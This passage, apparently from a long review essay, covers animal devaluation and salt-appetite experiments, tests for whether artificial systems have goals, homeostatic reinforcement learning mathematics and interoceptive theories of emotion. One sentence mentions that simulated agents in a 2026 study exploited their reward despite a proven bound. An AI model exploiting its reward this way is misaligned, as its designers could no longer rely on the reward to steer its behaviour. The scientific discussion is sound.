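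The two-day mice pressed much less after filling up on the flavour they had worked for (*p* < 0.0001). The seven-day mice pressed about as much on both days (*p* = 0.63). Manusky and colleagues also scored each mouse by dividing its presses on the devalued day by its total presses over both days. A mouse with 20 presses on the devalued day and 80 on the other scores 0.2, while a mouse that ignores the outcome's value scores about 0.5. The seven-day mice scored significantly closer to 0.5 than the two-day mice.

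The seven-day mice were also slow to respond when pressing began to delay their drinks. In a test with 26 of the mice, a droplet arrived every 20 seconds without a press, and each press restarted the 20-second wait. The two-day mice cut down on pressing, while the seven-day mice carried on and so got fewer drinks.

A related experiment with 39 mice suggests that the extra practice had not erased the mice's knowledge of the outcome. When the researchers temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that habits depend on, overtrained mice pressed less for the devalued flavour, as mice with little training do. Habit had instead taken over their lever pressing. A failed devaluation test therefore shows that the outcome is not controlling the behaviour at that moment, but the animal may still have the goal.

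Long training doesn't always produce habits. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that, after at least 100 training sessions, still pressed less for alcohol if they had drunk some beforehand. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many other studies found no habit after extensive practice.

The evidence in people is weaker still. Tricomi and colleagues found that people who had trained for three days kept pressing a key for a snack they had just eaten to fullness, while people who had trained for one day cut back. Three later studies failed to replicate the difference. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that the snacks had kept some of their value, since a participant who is full can still collect food for later. They used money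 instead, training 107 participants for one or three days and then changing one of the two outcomes from winning money to losing it. Most participants adjusted, and the length of training made no difference. Those who didn't adjust were more likely to have misunderstood the change. A reanalysis of two of the earlier studies found that apparent habits there also depended on how well the devaluation had worked. Researchers should therefore check that each subject no longer wants the outcome before calling that subject's response habitual.

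### The salt experiment

In most of these experiments, the animal consumes the outcome again before the test, so it can learn that the outcome has become less attractive. It is harder to explain how an animal could respond correctly to a need it has never had. Researchers can study this with salt because, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes, laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium.

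Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 female rats, each with a thin tube leading into its mouth. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and the tube then delivered a pulse of 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, was followed by a pleasant sugar solution, and a third lever was followed by nothing. Touching the levers did not change what the rats received. After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes stayed pressed against the far wall.

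The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it and within seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pushed it down over 1,000% more than on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and almost entirely ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Over 80% of the rats also made the tongue and paw movements that rats make when something tastes good, although they had always found the salt solution disgusting before.

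Later that day, the experimenters let the salt solution follow the lever again. The rats showed signs of pleasure at the taste 40 times as often as on any previous day, and their signs of disgust fell by more than half. Given free access to a weaker salt solution, they drank about 21 millilitres, compared with less than 3 in their normal state. Five days after the test, with their sodium levels restored, they lost much of their interest in the lever, even though they had not tasted the 9% solution in the meantime.

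Robinson and Berridge also examined the brains of 21 other rats for Fos, a protein that nerve cells produce after a burst of activity. In part of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, Fos was about 1,700% above normal in rats that were short of sodium and saw the salt lever. The shortage alone produced smaller increases in fewer regions. Each of the four conditions had only about five rats, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The behavioural experiment was also small, with 12 rats, but almost all of them reversed their behaviour, and the other two levers rule out the most obvious alternative explanations.

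Related experiments measured dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward and motivation. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, a salty taste lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below its resting level when their sodium was normal, and raised it well above that level when they were short of sodium. A change in need can also make a cue less attractive. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) found that a food cue triggered less dopamine release in rats that had just eaten, even without new pairings of the cue and food. Models such as *Reward Bases* reproduce these immediate changes by weighting what the animal has learned according to its bodily state.

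The salt experiment shows that a need can reverse the value of something an animal has learned about, before the animal has experienced the outcome while in need. It doesn't show goal-directed action in Dickinson and Balleine's sense, because nothing the rats did to the lever could bring them salt. The rats had learned that one event predicts another (Pavlovian learning), and the need made the predictor attractive.

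### Incentive learning

A change in a rat's bodily needs often has no immediate effect on how hard it works for an outcome. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained rats that were not hungry to press a lever for a food they had not had before. Some of the rats were then made hungry, but when tested with no food delivered, they pressed no more than rats that were still full. Other rats had already eaten the new food while hungry, and their pressing did change with their hunger. The rats had to learn how good the food was when they were hungry before hunger could affect their pressing. Psychologists call this incentive learning.

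Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues (1995), in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, trained hungry rats to press for pellets and then fed some of them until they were full. These rats went on pressing as much as hungry ones, unless they had also eaten the pellets while full. After longer training, even this experience made no difference. A second study traced this change to how much experience the rats had of eating the pellets while hungry, not to how much they had practised pressing, so it may not have been a habit, though it looked like one. When the researchers gave overtrained rats more pellets to eat while full, the rats again pressed less when full. Perhaps the long training had mostly made the rats surer that the pellets were good, so it took more evidence to change their behaviour.

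Baltz, Yalcinbas and colleagues (2018), in *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making*, tested mice a day after they had tasted the reward. The mice had learned to press a left lever to gain access to a right lever, which delivered sugar solution. They trained after only 2 hours without food. Eleven mice then went without food for 16 hours and received about 30 free deliveries of the solution over an hour. The next day, when they were hungry again, they could press the left lever for five minutes but got no reward. They pressed more than they had in training (*p* = 0.007), while five mice that had stayed on the 2-hour schedule did not. The direct comparison between the groups was of borderline significance (*p* = 0.05).

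In a follow-up, every mouse went without food for 16 hours, but only some tasted the sugar while hungry. Those mice pressed more (*p* = 0.03), whether they had tasted it in the training box or at home. Returning to the training box without sugar was not enough to increase pressing.

Baltz and colleagues also dampened activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, while mice tasted the sugar in their new state. Changes in hunger still changed how eagerly the mice licked, but the experience no longer affected how much they pressed the next day. So a mouse can enjoy a food more without updating the value that later guides its actions.

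### A possible reconciliation

Rats approach a salt lever as soon as they need salt, yet they don't press a food lever more when they get hungry. Salt being special can't fully explain this difference, because Robinson and Berridge cite earlier studies in which rats newly short of sodium also failed to work for salt until they had tasted it in that state. In *Motivational control of goal-directed action*, Dickinson and Balleine distinguished two ways in which hunger and thirst affect actions. A need can immediately strengthen the pull of cues that the animal associates with a relevant outcome, but the animal must experience that outcome while in need before the need changes how much it values the outcome when choosing an action. This describes the pattern well but doesn't explain why the brain would work this way.

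Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's motivational systems for AI safety research, has proposed a hypothesis to explain this. When an animal considers an action, its brain predicts how well things will go in general, based on what has turned out well before. It also makes many narrower predictions about the body, such as that a salty taste is coming, which prepare the body to respond. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem compare these narrower predictions with the body's present state. If sodium is low and a salty taste seems imminent, the circuits favor whatever action the animal is considering. The animal would not have to learn this rule, because evolution built it in.

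In Byrnes's account, bodily predictions fade quickly when time or extra steps separate the animal from the outcome. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds and the liquid followed at once, so the prediction of salt was strong. In a typical food experiment, the rat has to press the lever, walk to a food tray and push open a flap. At the lever, the prediction of eating is too weak to reach the innate circuits. Only the general prediction extends that far ahead, and hunger can't affect it until the rat has eaten that food while hungry.

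Dickinson has described an experience of his own that fits this account. On holiday in Sicily, he ate watermelon in the afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he got thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He began to feel nauseous only near the stalls, and he gagged when he put the fruit in his mouth.

The 1992 experiment provides better evidence. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom opened the flap to the food tray. Rats trained full and tested hungry pressed slowly but opened the flap often. The change in hunger immediately affected flap opening, the step closest to the food, but not lever pressing. The smell of food behind the flap might explain this, but a more careful study three years later also found that tasting the food mattered more for lever pressing than for flap opening.

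In a 1983 experiment, Dickinson and a colleague trained rats to press a lever for a drink. For some rats the lever produced salt water, while others got plain water from the lever and salt water without pressing. When the rats later ran short of sodium, they pressed more, even though they had never tasted salt in that state. This seems at first to count against Byrnes, but both groups pressed equally, and if the rats had been pressing to get salt, the first group should have pressed more. Byrnes suggests that the cage itself made the rats expect salt, and that this general excitement led them to do the most obvious thing, which was to press the lever.

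Byrnes developed the hypothesis to fit results that were already known, so they support it only modestly. He also accepts that other explanations are possible. The rats in the salt experiment may have learned from eating slightly salty food during earlier, mild sodium shortages. Robinson and Berridge think the distinctive cue was the important factor. Experimenters could test Byrnes's timing explanation directly by adding a delay between the salt lever and the liquid, or by building a food lever that delivers a drink straight into the mouth. If Byrnes is right, the delay should make the salt lever less attractive, and hungry rats should press the food lever more without having to taste the drink first.

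### Goals without a current need

The experiments consistently show that bodily needs change how much an animal values an outcome. However, the tests for goal-directed action don't include bodily needs as a criterion. An experimenter can devalue food by making an animal full, but nausea also works. With people, an experimenter can change how much money a key press earns. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues' participants stopped pressing for an outcome that now lost them money, which was a response to a rule rather than to a change in their bodies.

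Some descriptions of goal-directed action refer to the body. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* describes such action as "motivated by states of the internal environment". But the paper requires only that an agent know what its actions cause and select them using a representation of the desired outcome. An agent with no changing internal environment could meet both requirements.

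Animals also pursue outcomes that correct no known bodily deficit. A rat that has eaten and drunk its fill will still explore a new cage. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, mention both hunger and curiosity as sources of desire, with the examples of a hungry rat pulling a lever and a curious scientist running an experiment. Someone who thinks that all goals come from drives could reply that curiosity is also a drive. If so, some internal variable should drift out of its range when the animal has nothing to explore and return to that range when it does. If exploring helped the animal's ancestors find food, that would explain why animals are curious, but it wouldn't show that a present deficit makes them explore.

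These experiments don't refute the constitutive claim, since every rat, mouse and student in them has a body that maintains itself. They also don't refute part of the causal claim. People may value money only because it has brought them food and comfort, and an animal that had never needed anything might never have developed any goals. Researchers can't raise such an animal, but they can build artificial systems that have no needs.

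### Tests for any system

The animal experiments can be adapted to systems that don't eat. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes using similar interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from systems with mechanisms that store and stabilise them. The table sets out five tests for a robot that has learned to deliver parcels to a particular house. By Dickinson and Balleine's standard, the robot imitates the goal if its movements are learned responses to cues and no stored outcome guides them.

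| Test | What the tester does | If the robot has the goal | If the robot imitates it | Can a system without a body pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devalue the outcome | Informs the robot that the customer has moved away, and gives no feedback on deliveries | It doesn't set off, even the first time | It sets off as usual until failures retrain it | Yes |
| Break the link between action and outcome | Arranges for the parcels to arrive whether or not the robot carries them | It stops carrying them once it has learned this | It keeps carrying them | Yes |
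| Shift an internal need | Drains the battery further than it ever ran down in training | Charging takes priority over delivering, perhaps only after some experience of charging in this state | Its priorities stay the same | Only if it has an internal variable that its actions affect |
| Alter the stored goal | Replaces the internal record of the address | It plans a whole new route to the new address | There is no such record, so tampering only disrupts its movements | Yes |
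| Check consistency in new settings | Blocks the usual road or moves the robot to a different starting point | It finds another way to the same house | It repeats old turns and ends up somewhere else | Yes |

A devaluation test is informative only if the system has to work out the consequences for itself. A robot could learn to stop whenever it receives the word "cancelled", as a rat can learn to stop when a light goes off. News that the customer has moved away is a better test, if training never paired such news with stopping. That condition is especially hard to meet with language models, whose training text covers almost every ordinary reason for changing a plan.

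The theories differ only on the need test, which is the most important of the five for someone who thinks that goals depend on drives. By Dickinson and Balleine's standard, a system can have goals without passing it, and a system that passes may have shown only that it has a drive. Even an animal can fail at first, as rats did when they had never eaten the food while hungry. The test doesn't apply to a system with no internal variable to shift, so such a system doesn't fail it.

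A thermostat shows why one test is not enough. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 22 degrees, the thermostat heats the room to 22, so it passes the test of changing the stored goal. But if someone disconnects the radiators, it keeps signalling for heat in a cold room because it cannot learn that this no longer works.

A system can also pass the test with the wrong goal. For example, a delivery robot that seeks out red doors would still find its way around a blocked road. The tester can identify the robot's goal by changing one thing at a time, such as repainting the customer's door and then telling the robot that red doors no longer matter. If it still goes to a red door, either red doors are still its goal despite the message, or it is acting from habit. Testing it on an unfamiliar street would help distinguish these, because habits depend on familiar cues.

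A system without a body could pass every test except the one that requires a bodily need. It would then meet both of Dickinson and Balleine's conditions, on the same kind of evidence psychologists use to conclude that a rat is acting to get food. Defenders of the self-maintenance view would still call this goal imitation, because none of the five tests detects a metabolism.

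## The mathematics of homeostatic reinforcement learning

Food is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one. Homeostatic reinforcement learning expresses this as a formula for reward. Keramati and Gutkin proposed the formula in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), and their 2014 paper extended the theory and compared it with animal experiments. The theory is the most exact account so far of how a bodily need could produce a goal, and engineers can use it to train artificial agents.

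### From needs to rewards

The model describes a body as a list of numbers, one for each internal variable. For example, *h*₁ might be stored energy and *h*₂ the amount of water in the body. Each variable has a set point, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. The drive, *D*, is a single number that measures how far the whole body is from its set points:

*D* = (|*s*₁ − *h*₁|ⁿ + |*s*₂ − *h*₂|ⁿ + …)¹ᐟᵐ

The drive is calculated by raising the size of each deviation, ignoring its direction, to the power *n*, adding the results, and taking the *m*-th root. If *n* and *m* are both 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance from the set point. Keramati and Gutkin make *n* larger than *m*, and *m* larger than 1, so with a single variable, doubling the deviation more than doubles the drive. The value of *m* determines how different needs affect one another.

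An outcome such as a meal changes the internal variables. If it adds *k* units to a variable *h*, the reward is the drive before the meal minus the drive after it:

*r* = *D*(*h*) − *D*(*h* + *k*)

Suppose an animal's energy has a set point of 10 and is now at 4, and each meal adds 3 units. If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of its deviation from the set point.

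| Meal | Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 7 | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Second | 7 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 10 | 13 | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The three meals are identical, but the second earns a third as much reward as the first because the animal is less hungry, an effect called satiation. The third earns a negative reward because it takes the animal past its set point, so the animal learns to stop after two. If every meal earned a fixed reward of 10, the animal would never have a reason to stop eating.

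Some older models also make reward depend on hunger, but they multiply the size of the meal by the size of the need, so a bigger meal is always better for a hungry animal. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, reward rises with the size of the meal and then falls. From an energy of 4, a meal of 6 units gives a reward of 36, but a meal of 12 gives no reward, because it leaves the animal as far above the set point as it was below. Treating a surplus as equivalent to an equal deficit is a simplification, since an animal can usually survive being overfed for longer than it can survive starving.

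### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

The rewards in the table add up to 27, which is the starting drive of 36 minus the final drive of 9. This is no coincidence. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*₁, *D*₂ and *D*₃ are the drives after each meal, the total is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + (*D*₂ − *D*₃) = *D*₀ − *D*₃

Each drive in the middle is added once and subtracted once, so the sum telescopes. However many steps there are, the total reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. Since a drive cannot be negative, the total can never exceed the starting drive. Metoyer (2026) proves in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that this ceiling also holds when later rewards count for less, but Metoyer's agents still exploited the reward.

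RL agents usually do discount later rewards, multiplying them by *γ* for each step of delay. The middle terms then no longer cancel completely. *D*₁ appears in the first reward with a minus and in the second with a plus, but the second reward counts only *γ* times as much, which leaves −(1 − *γ*)*D*₁. The same happens to every later drive, so the total discounted reward is

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …)

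The sum in the second bracket is the agent's total deviation from its set point, with later deviations counting for less. The agent cannot change *D*₀, and 1 − *γ* is positive, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering its total deviation. This proves Keramati and Gutkin's main theorem, that the policy collecting the most discounted reward is also the one that keeps the body closest to its set point.

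Their proof covers paths that end at the set point. When a path ends somewhere else, the formula still works if the final deviation is treated as lasting forever, because an agent that stays where it is earns no further reward. Where the path ends can matter in a short experiment. Suppose two agents start with a drive of 9 and act for two steps. One reaches its set point on the first step and drifts back to a drive of 9 on the second, while the other stays at 9 on the first step and reaches its set point on the second. With *γ* at 0.9, the first agent has less discounted deviation over the two steps (8.1 against 9) but earns much less discounted reward (0.9 against 8.1). Over a long life the final state has little weight, and the aims of maximizing reward and minimizing deviation agree.

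### Why the path matters only with discounting

If the agent does not discount, *γ* is 1 and the second part of the formula disappears, leaving only the starting and final drives. Suppose one animal's energy rises from 4 to 7, then to 10, and stays there. Another's falls from 4 to 1 before rising to 7 and then 10. Without discounting, both animals receive a total reward of 36, although the second came close to starving. With *γ* at 0.9, the first receives 35.1 and the second only 27.1. Similarly, a hiker who wins a point for every metre of descent and loses one for every metre of ascent gets the same score on every route between two places, unless points are worth more early in the walk.

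In their 2014 paper, Keramati and Gutkin concluded that animals must discount future rewards to stay stable, and offered this as an explanation of why they do. One referee thought the argument solved a problem the theory itself had created. An animal whose body temperature reaches 45°C dies, so it can't compensate by cooling down later. The referee found it more plausible that animals discount the future because it is hard to predict. In reply, Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the claim that theirs was the only possible explanation.

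They also simulated agents that learned to avoid extreme states without visiting them first. An agent started 30 units from its set point, without knowing which actions were good, and could move its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. A long run of steps in the wrong direction was unlikely, because every such step brought a punishment that made the agent less likely to repeat it. In a million steps, it never got more than 40 units from its set point. But when the researchers ran 100,000 agents for 1,500 steps each, the largest deviation was 61 units, about twice the starting distance. That would be safe only if the lethal limit were farther out.

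Stability requires discounting only because reward is defined as a change in drive. Suppose the agent instead received a penalty equal to its drive at every step. The total penalty would be 9 + 0 + 0 = 9 for the first of the two animals above and 81 + 9 + 0 = 90 for the second, so the path would matter even without discounting.

### Animal behaviour that the model reproduces

The model can explain why animals act before they have a need. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue each day and then injected them with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the rats got the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm up in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same.

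Suppose a cue signals a two-degree drop in temperature. An agent that does nothing has a drive of 0 before the drop and 4 after it. If the agent first warms itself by one degree, it is one degree too warm before the drop and one degree too cold afterwards, with a drive of 1 each time. Leaving the set point for a while therefore reduces the total drive from 4 to 2. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can also learn deliberate actions of this kind, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue predicts cold.

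Risk aversion follows from the shape of the drive. From an energy of 4, a certain gain of 3 units gives a reward of 27. An even chance of gaining 6 units or nothing gives 36 or 0, an average of 18, although the average gain in energy is the same. In a simulation with two compartments that supplied the same energy on average, the agent learned to prefer the one with the steadier supply. Yoshida and colleagues add in their 2025 review that the model predicts loss aversion. At an energy of 7, gaining 3 units gives a reward of 9, but losing 3 gives a reward of −27.

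Needs can also compete. Thirst makes animals work less for food, and hunger suppresses sexual behaviour. Suppose an animal is 2 units short of food, and a meal would make up the whole shortage. If it isn't thirsty, the reward for the meal is 4. If it is also 3 units short of water, the reward is only about 0.85, because thirst dominates the total drive and remains after the meal. This result depends on the exponents. If *n* is 2 and *m* is 1, the drive is a plain sum of squares, and one need has no effect on the reward for meeting another. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues, 2024) uses this simpler sum for a simulated four-legged animal that needs two nutrients.

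Keramati and Gutkin separated what an animal tastes from what its body receives in order to explain some findings. In an experiment with thirsty pigeons, pecking a yellow key delivered water either into the mouth or straight into the stomach. Birds that got the water by mouth pecked more and more, then slowed down as their thirst faded. The other birds never developed a habit of pecking the key, although the water would have relieved their thirst just as well. In the model, the agent calculates its reward from a taste-based estimate of how much the water will change its internal state, while the state itself changes by the real amount. Water that bypasses the mouth has no taste, so the agent gets no reward for it.

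The same idea explains why animals like saccharin, which tastes sweet but contains no energy. It also limits the theorem, because seeking reward keeps the body stable only if the estimates are right on average. Keramati and Gutkin model overeating by giving very tasty food a bonus unrelated to need. In the meal example, a bonus of 18 per meal has the same effect as moving the set point from 10 to 13.

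The formula correctly predicts the result of the salt experiment, in which rats sought out a disgusting salt solution as soon as they needed sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies a one-variable version to this appetite, in which salt has a positive reward below the sodium set point and a negative reward at the set point. The formula alone doesn't explain why hunger often had no effect on rats' lever pressing until they had tasted the food while hungry. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the Pavlovian system applies the formula directly when a need changes and the goal-directed system does not, but the formula doesn't require this difference.

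One referee thought that the free parameters weakened the claim that the theory shows what is optimal, and another doubted that any result could refute it. Keramati and Gutkin replied that they had chosen the parameters to fit the first part of each experiment and then used the same values to predict the rest. They also added new predictions. For example, if a lever that used to deliver 1 gram of food suddenly delivers an eighth of a gram, the model predicts a short burst of pressing before the animal settles into a new steady rate. Simpler feedback models predict an immediate change from one steady rate to another. Experiments like this would test the theory better than fitting old data, because their results could contradict it.

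### Continuous time and connected needs

In the basic model, nothing happens to the body unless the agent acts, so an agent could reach its set point once and then do nothing for the rest of its life. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave the agent a body that changes all the time. They also objected that the original discount factor counts actions rather than time, so that an hour's wait and a second's wait can count the same. In their version, reward at each moment is the speed at which the drive is falling. They prove the same theorem, with the total discounted reward equal to

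*D*₀ + ln(*γ*) × *J*

where *J* is the discounted deviation added up over all future time. The natural logarithm of a number between 0 and 1 is negative, so more deviation again means less reward. Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, present a later version with a simulated agent that has to keep balancing two resources.

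Discrete-time models can also represent a changing body. In Keramati and Gutkin's own simulation of risk, the agent used up energy on every trial, and the needs of Metoyer's agents grew at every step. The telescoping sum still works, because it doesn't matter whether an action or metabolism changed the drive. The continuous version mainly adds a better treatment of delays.

If an agent at its set point burns one unit of energy, it earns −1, and it earns 1 when it eats the unit back. If it eats one step later and *γ* is 0.9, the two rewards are together worth −0.1. An agent that stayed at its set point would earn 0, so an agent can't increase its total reward by letting itself go hungry before eating.

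In a 2025 review, Yoshida and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of control theory. The cost function depends only on the internal state, but the agent's actions mostly affect the outside world. A thirsty animal can't directly raise the water level in its body, so it has to walk to a stream. On this view, animals forage for ways to control their bodies rather than for reward. The researchers also discuss needs that affect one another. During an infection, a fever moves body temperature away from its usual value but helps the immune system recover, so the total deviation may be smaller in the long run. An agent that looks ahead can learn to accept the temporary deviation.

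### Active inference

Active inference, which grew out of the free-energy principle in neuroscience, accounts for similar behaviour without using rewards. In this theory, an animal's preferred states are the ones it expects to be in. An unusual state, such as a very cold body, has high surprise, defined as the negative logarithm of the state's probability. An animal can reduce surprise by changing its model of the world or by changing the world (Kapelko, 2026, *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*). Keramati and Gutkin link the two theories by giving each internal state a probability proportional to *e*⁻ᴰ, which makes surprise equal to drive, apart from a constant. In the meal example, an energy of 7 is about 0.0001 times as probable as an energy of 10. A referee who wrote as the originator of the free-energy principle found it "a little self-evident"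 that optimal control could be applied to homeostasis, and asked why homeostasis would require it. The two theories use different methods of calculation, but both need some process to fix the preferred states in advance. An "expectation" of this kind works as a preference, since a starving rat still tries to get food instead of learning to expect hunger.

### Reduction to ordinary reinforcement learning

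RL theory usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and the rewards. The probabilities and rewards can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. An agent that gets hungry seems to break this rule, because the same meal in the same kitchen can earn it a reward of 27 on one occasion and −9 on another.

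Keramati and Gutkin solve this by counting the internal variables as part of the state. Being in the kitchen with an energy of 4 is then a different state from being there with an energy of 10, and eating has a fixed reward in each. This makes homeostatic RL an ordinary RL problem with a particular reward. The agent follows a single policy to eat when hungry and rest when full, just as a chess program plays different moves in different positions. But the number of states grows quickly. Ten places, 20 levels of energy and 20 levels of water make 4,000 states, so agents with many needs have to rely on approximations.

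The reward also resembles the extra rewards that engineers often add to guide an agent while it learns, a technique called reward shaping. This can backfire. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a football-playing agent that is rewarded for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. One safe method is to assign each state a number, called its potential, and add *γ* times the potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one. *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (Dayan, 2022) explains that such additions work as hints about which states are good. Without discounting, they cancel out whenever the agent returns to where it started, so it gains no extra reward by going round in circles.

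If the potential is the negative of the drive, the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

*r* = [*D*(before) − *γD*(after)] − (1 − *γ*)*D*(after)

The part in square brackets is a safe hint of this kind, and the rest is a small penalty for being away from the set point. In a task with no fixed end, an agent that received only the penalty would therefore have the same best policy as one that received the full reward, although the hint can still make learning easier. Yoshida, Daikoku and colleagues (2021) compared several definitions of reward in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis* and found that the change in drive performed best. Without discounting, *γ* is 1, so the penalty is zero and only the hint is left, which is why the path stops mattering.

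### Whether homeostatic agents differ in kind

Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues write that ordinary RL sets the reward arbitrarily and places it in the environment, whereas homeostatic RL constructs it inside the agent's body. Yet in their own simulation, they put both set points at zero, multiplied the reduction in drive by 100, and subtracted penalties for poor posture and for effort. The animal's body was part of the same simulation as the floor and the food. The 2025 review also warns against taking "internal" and "external" too literally, because it is often hard to say where an agent ends.

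A homeostatic agent may differ in practice from other agents in what it can sense. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes using estimates of the internal state to provide the main reward signal and to control how the agent adapts. Yoshida (2025) points out that an agent that senses its internal state also receives information about its reward. With a memory, it may be able to use this information to adjust to new conditions. This could be an advantage, but engineers could also let any other agent observe its reward.

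Homeostatic agents' internal variables still affect their behavior after training ends, so the reduction doesn't show that these agents lack drives. Researchers also use Markov decision processes to describe rats, so fitting that description doesn't count against having real goals.

The reduction does rule out the idea that the reward formula by itself creates a new kind of agent. The proof never uses the fact that *D* measures the state of a body. If *D* were the squared distance between a game piece and a flag, the rewards would telescope and the theorem would still hold. One referee noted that the result is true only because of how Keramati and Gutkin define drive and reward, and Keramati and Gutkin added "within this framework" to their abstract. Anyone who thinks that homeostatic agents have a special kind of goal must therefore point to something outside the formula. The best candidate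 is that an animal dies if its energy runs out. A programmer can imitate this by ending the simulation when a variable leaves its permitted range, as Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues did, but ending on failure is not specific to homeostatic agents, since a chess game also ends when a player loses.

For the same reason, the model gives little support to the causal claim that goals arise only from drives. It shows how a drive can generate a reward, but its learning algorithm works with rewards from any source. Keramati and Gutkin say that the theory doesn't yet cover rewards such as novelty and companionship, for which they know of no regulated variable.

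Keramati and Gutkin suggest that in animals, evolution supplies the exponents as well as the set points. They also note that if several processes balance so that a variable settles at some value, mathematicians can treat that value as a set point and write a drive function for it. By this reasoning, they could also write one for a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, so the existence of a drive function doesn't show that a system has needs.

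People choose a machine's set points. Yoshida (2018) tried to make this choice less arbitrary by treating survival as an optimization problem and deriving the reward from it. The resulting agents learned to eat food and avoid poison, but a designer still had to decide what counted as survival. Those who think a machine's goals are borrowed from its designers can say the same of its set points. The mathematics can't settle this dispute, because the agent in the meal example would learn the same behaviour whether evolution or an engineer had chosen the number 10.

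## Interoceptive theories of emotion and evidence from human patients

Homeostatic reinforcement learning represents the body's state as a list of numbers, but people also feel that state, as hunger, a racing heart or a tight stomach. Several theories of emotion hold that these feelings help people make decisions. If so, people whose brains get less information from their bodies should make worse decisions. Psychologists have tested patients with injuries and nerve disorders that cause roughly this condition.

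### James, Lange and Damasio

In the 1880s, William James and Carl Lange independently proposed that an emotion is the perception of a change in the body. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, give the standard example of someone who meets a bear and is afraid because she runs. On this theory, her fear can't explain why she started running, though remembering it might lead her to avoid the woods in future.

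According to Antonio Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, when a person considers an option, the brain revives the bodily reaction that followed similar choices in the past. This reaction, the somatic marker, marks the option as promising or dangerous, and the person then reasons carefully only about the promising ones. For example, someone who once lost money on a loan to a friend may feel her stomach tighten when another friend asks for one, before she has worked out whether she can afford it.

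The reaction can take place in the body, through what Damasio calls the body loop, or the brain can simulate it without waiting for the body, through the as-if loop. Either way, markers narrow down the options, and ordinary cost-benefit reasoning chooses among those that remain. The theory therefore implies that a person without markers would choose badly or endlessly put off choosing when a situation was too complex to calculate, but not that she would have no goals.

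### Interoceptive inference and constructed emotion

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks that the brain has to infer the state of the body, much as it infers what is in front of the eyes. Interoceptive inference works as follows, using body temperature as a simplified example:

1. The brain predicts the state of the body, say a temperature of 37.0 degrees.
2. Signals arrive from the body and indicate 36.5 degrees.
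3. The brain compares the two and finds an error of −0.5 degrees.
4. It reduces the error by changing the prediction, by acting on the body, or both.

How much the prediction changes depends on how far the brain trusts the signal:

new estimate = prediction + *w* × error

Here *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the signal seems more reliable than the prediction. If *w* is 0.9, the estimate falls to 36.55 degrees, and the brain mostly accepts that the body is cold. If *w* is 0.1, it falls only to 36.95, and most of the error remains until the person warms up by shivering or putting on a coat. A firmly held prediction therefore works like a set point. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, argue that the brain must hold its predictions about the body more firmly than those about the outside world, because an animal survives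 only if its internal variables stay within narrow ranges.

Seth's account applies active inference to the body. In this account, an emotion is the brain's best guess about what is causing the body's signals, and the person can act on any prediction errors that the guess leaves unexplained.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett puts more weight on learned concepts. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain constantly anticipates what the body will need, and people experience the results as feeling good or bad, calm or worked up. The brain turns these vague feelings into a particular emotion by applying concepts from past experience and culture. A racing heart can give a speaker a sense of urgency, but whether she looks for a way out or walks on stage depends partly on whether she experiences it as nervousness or excitement.

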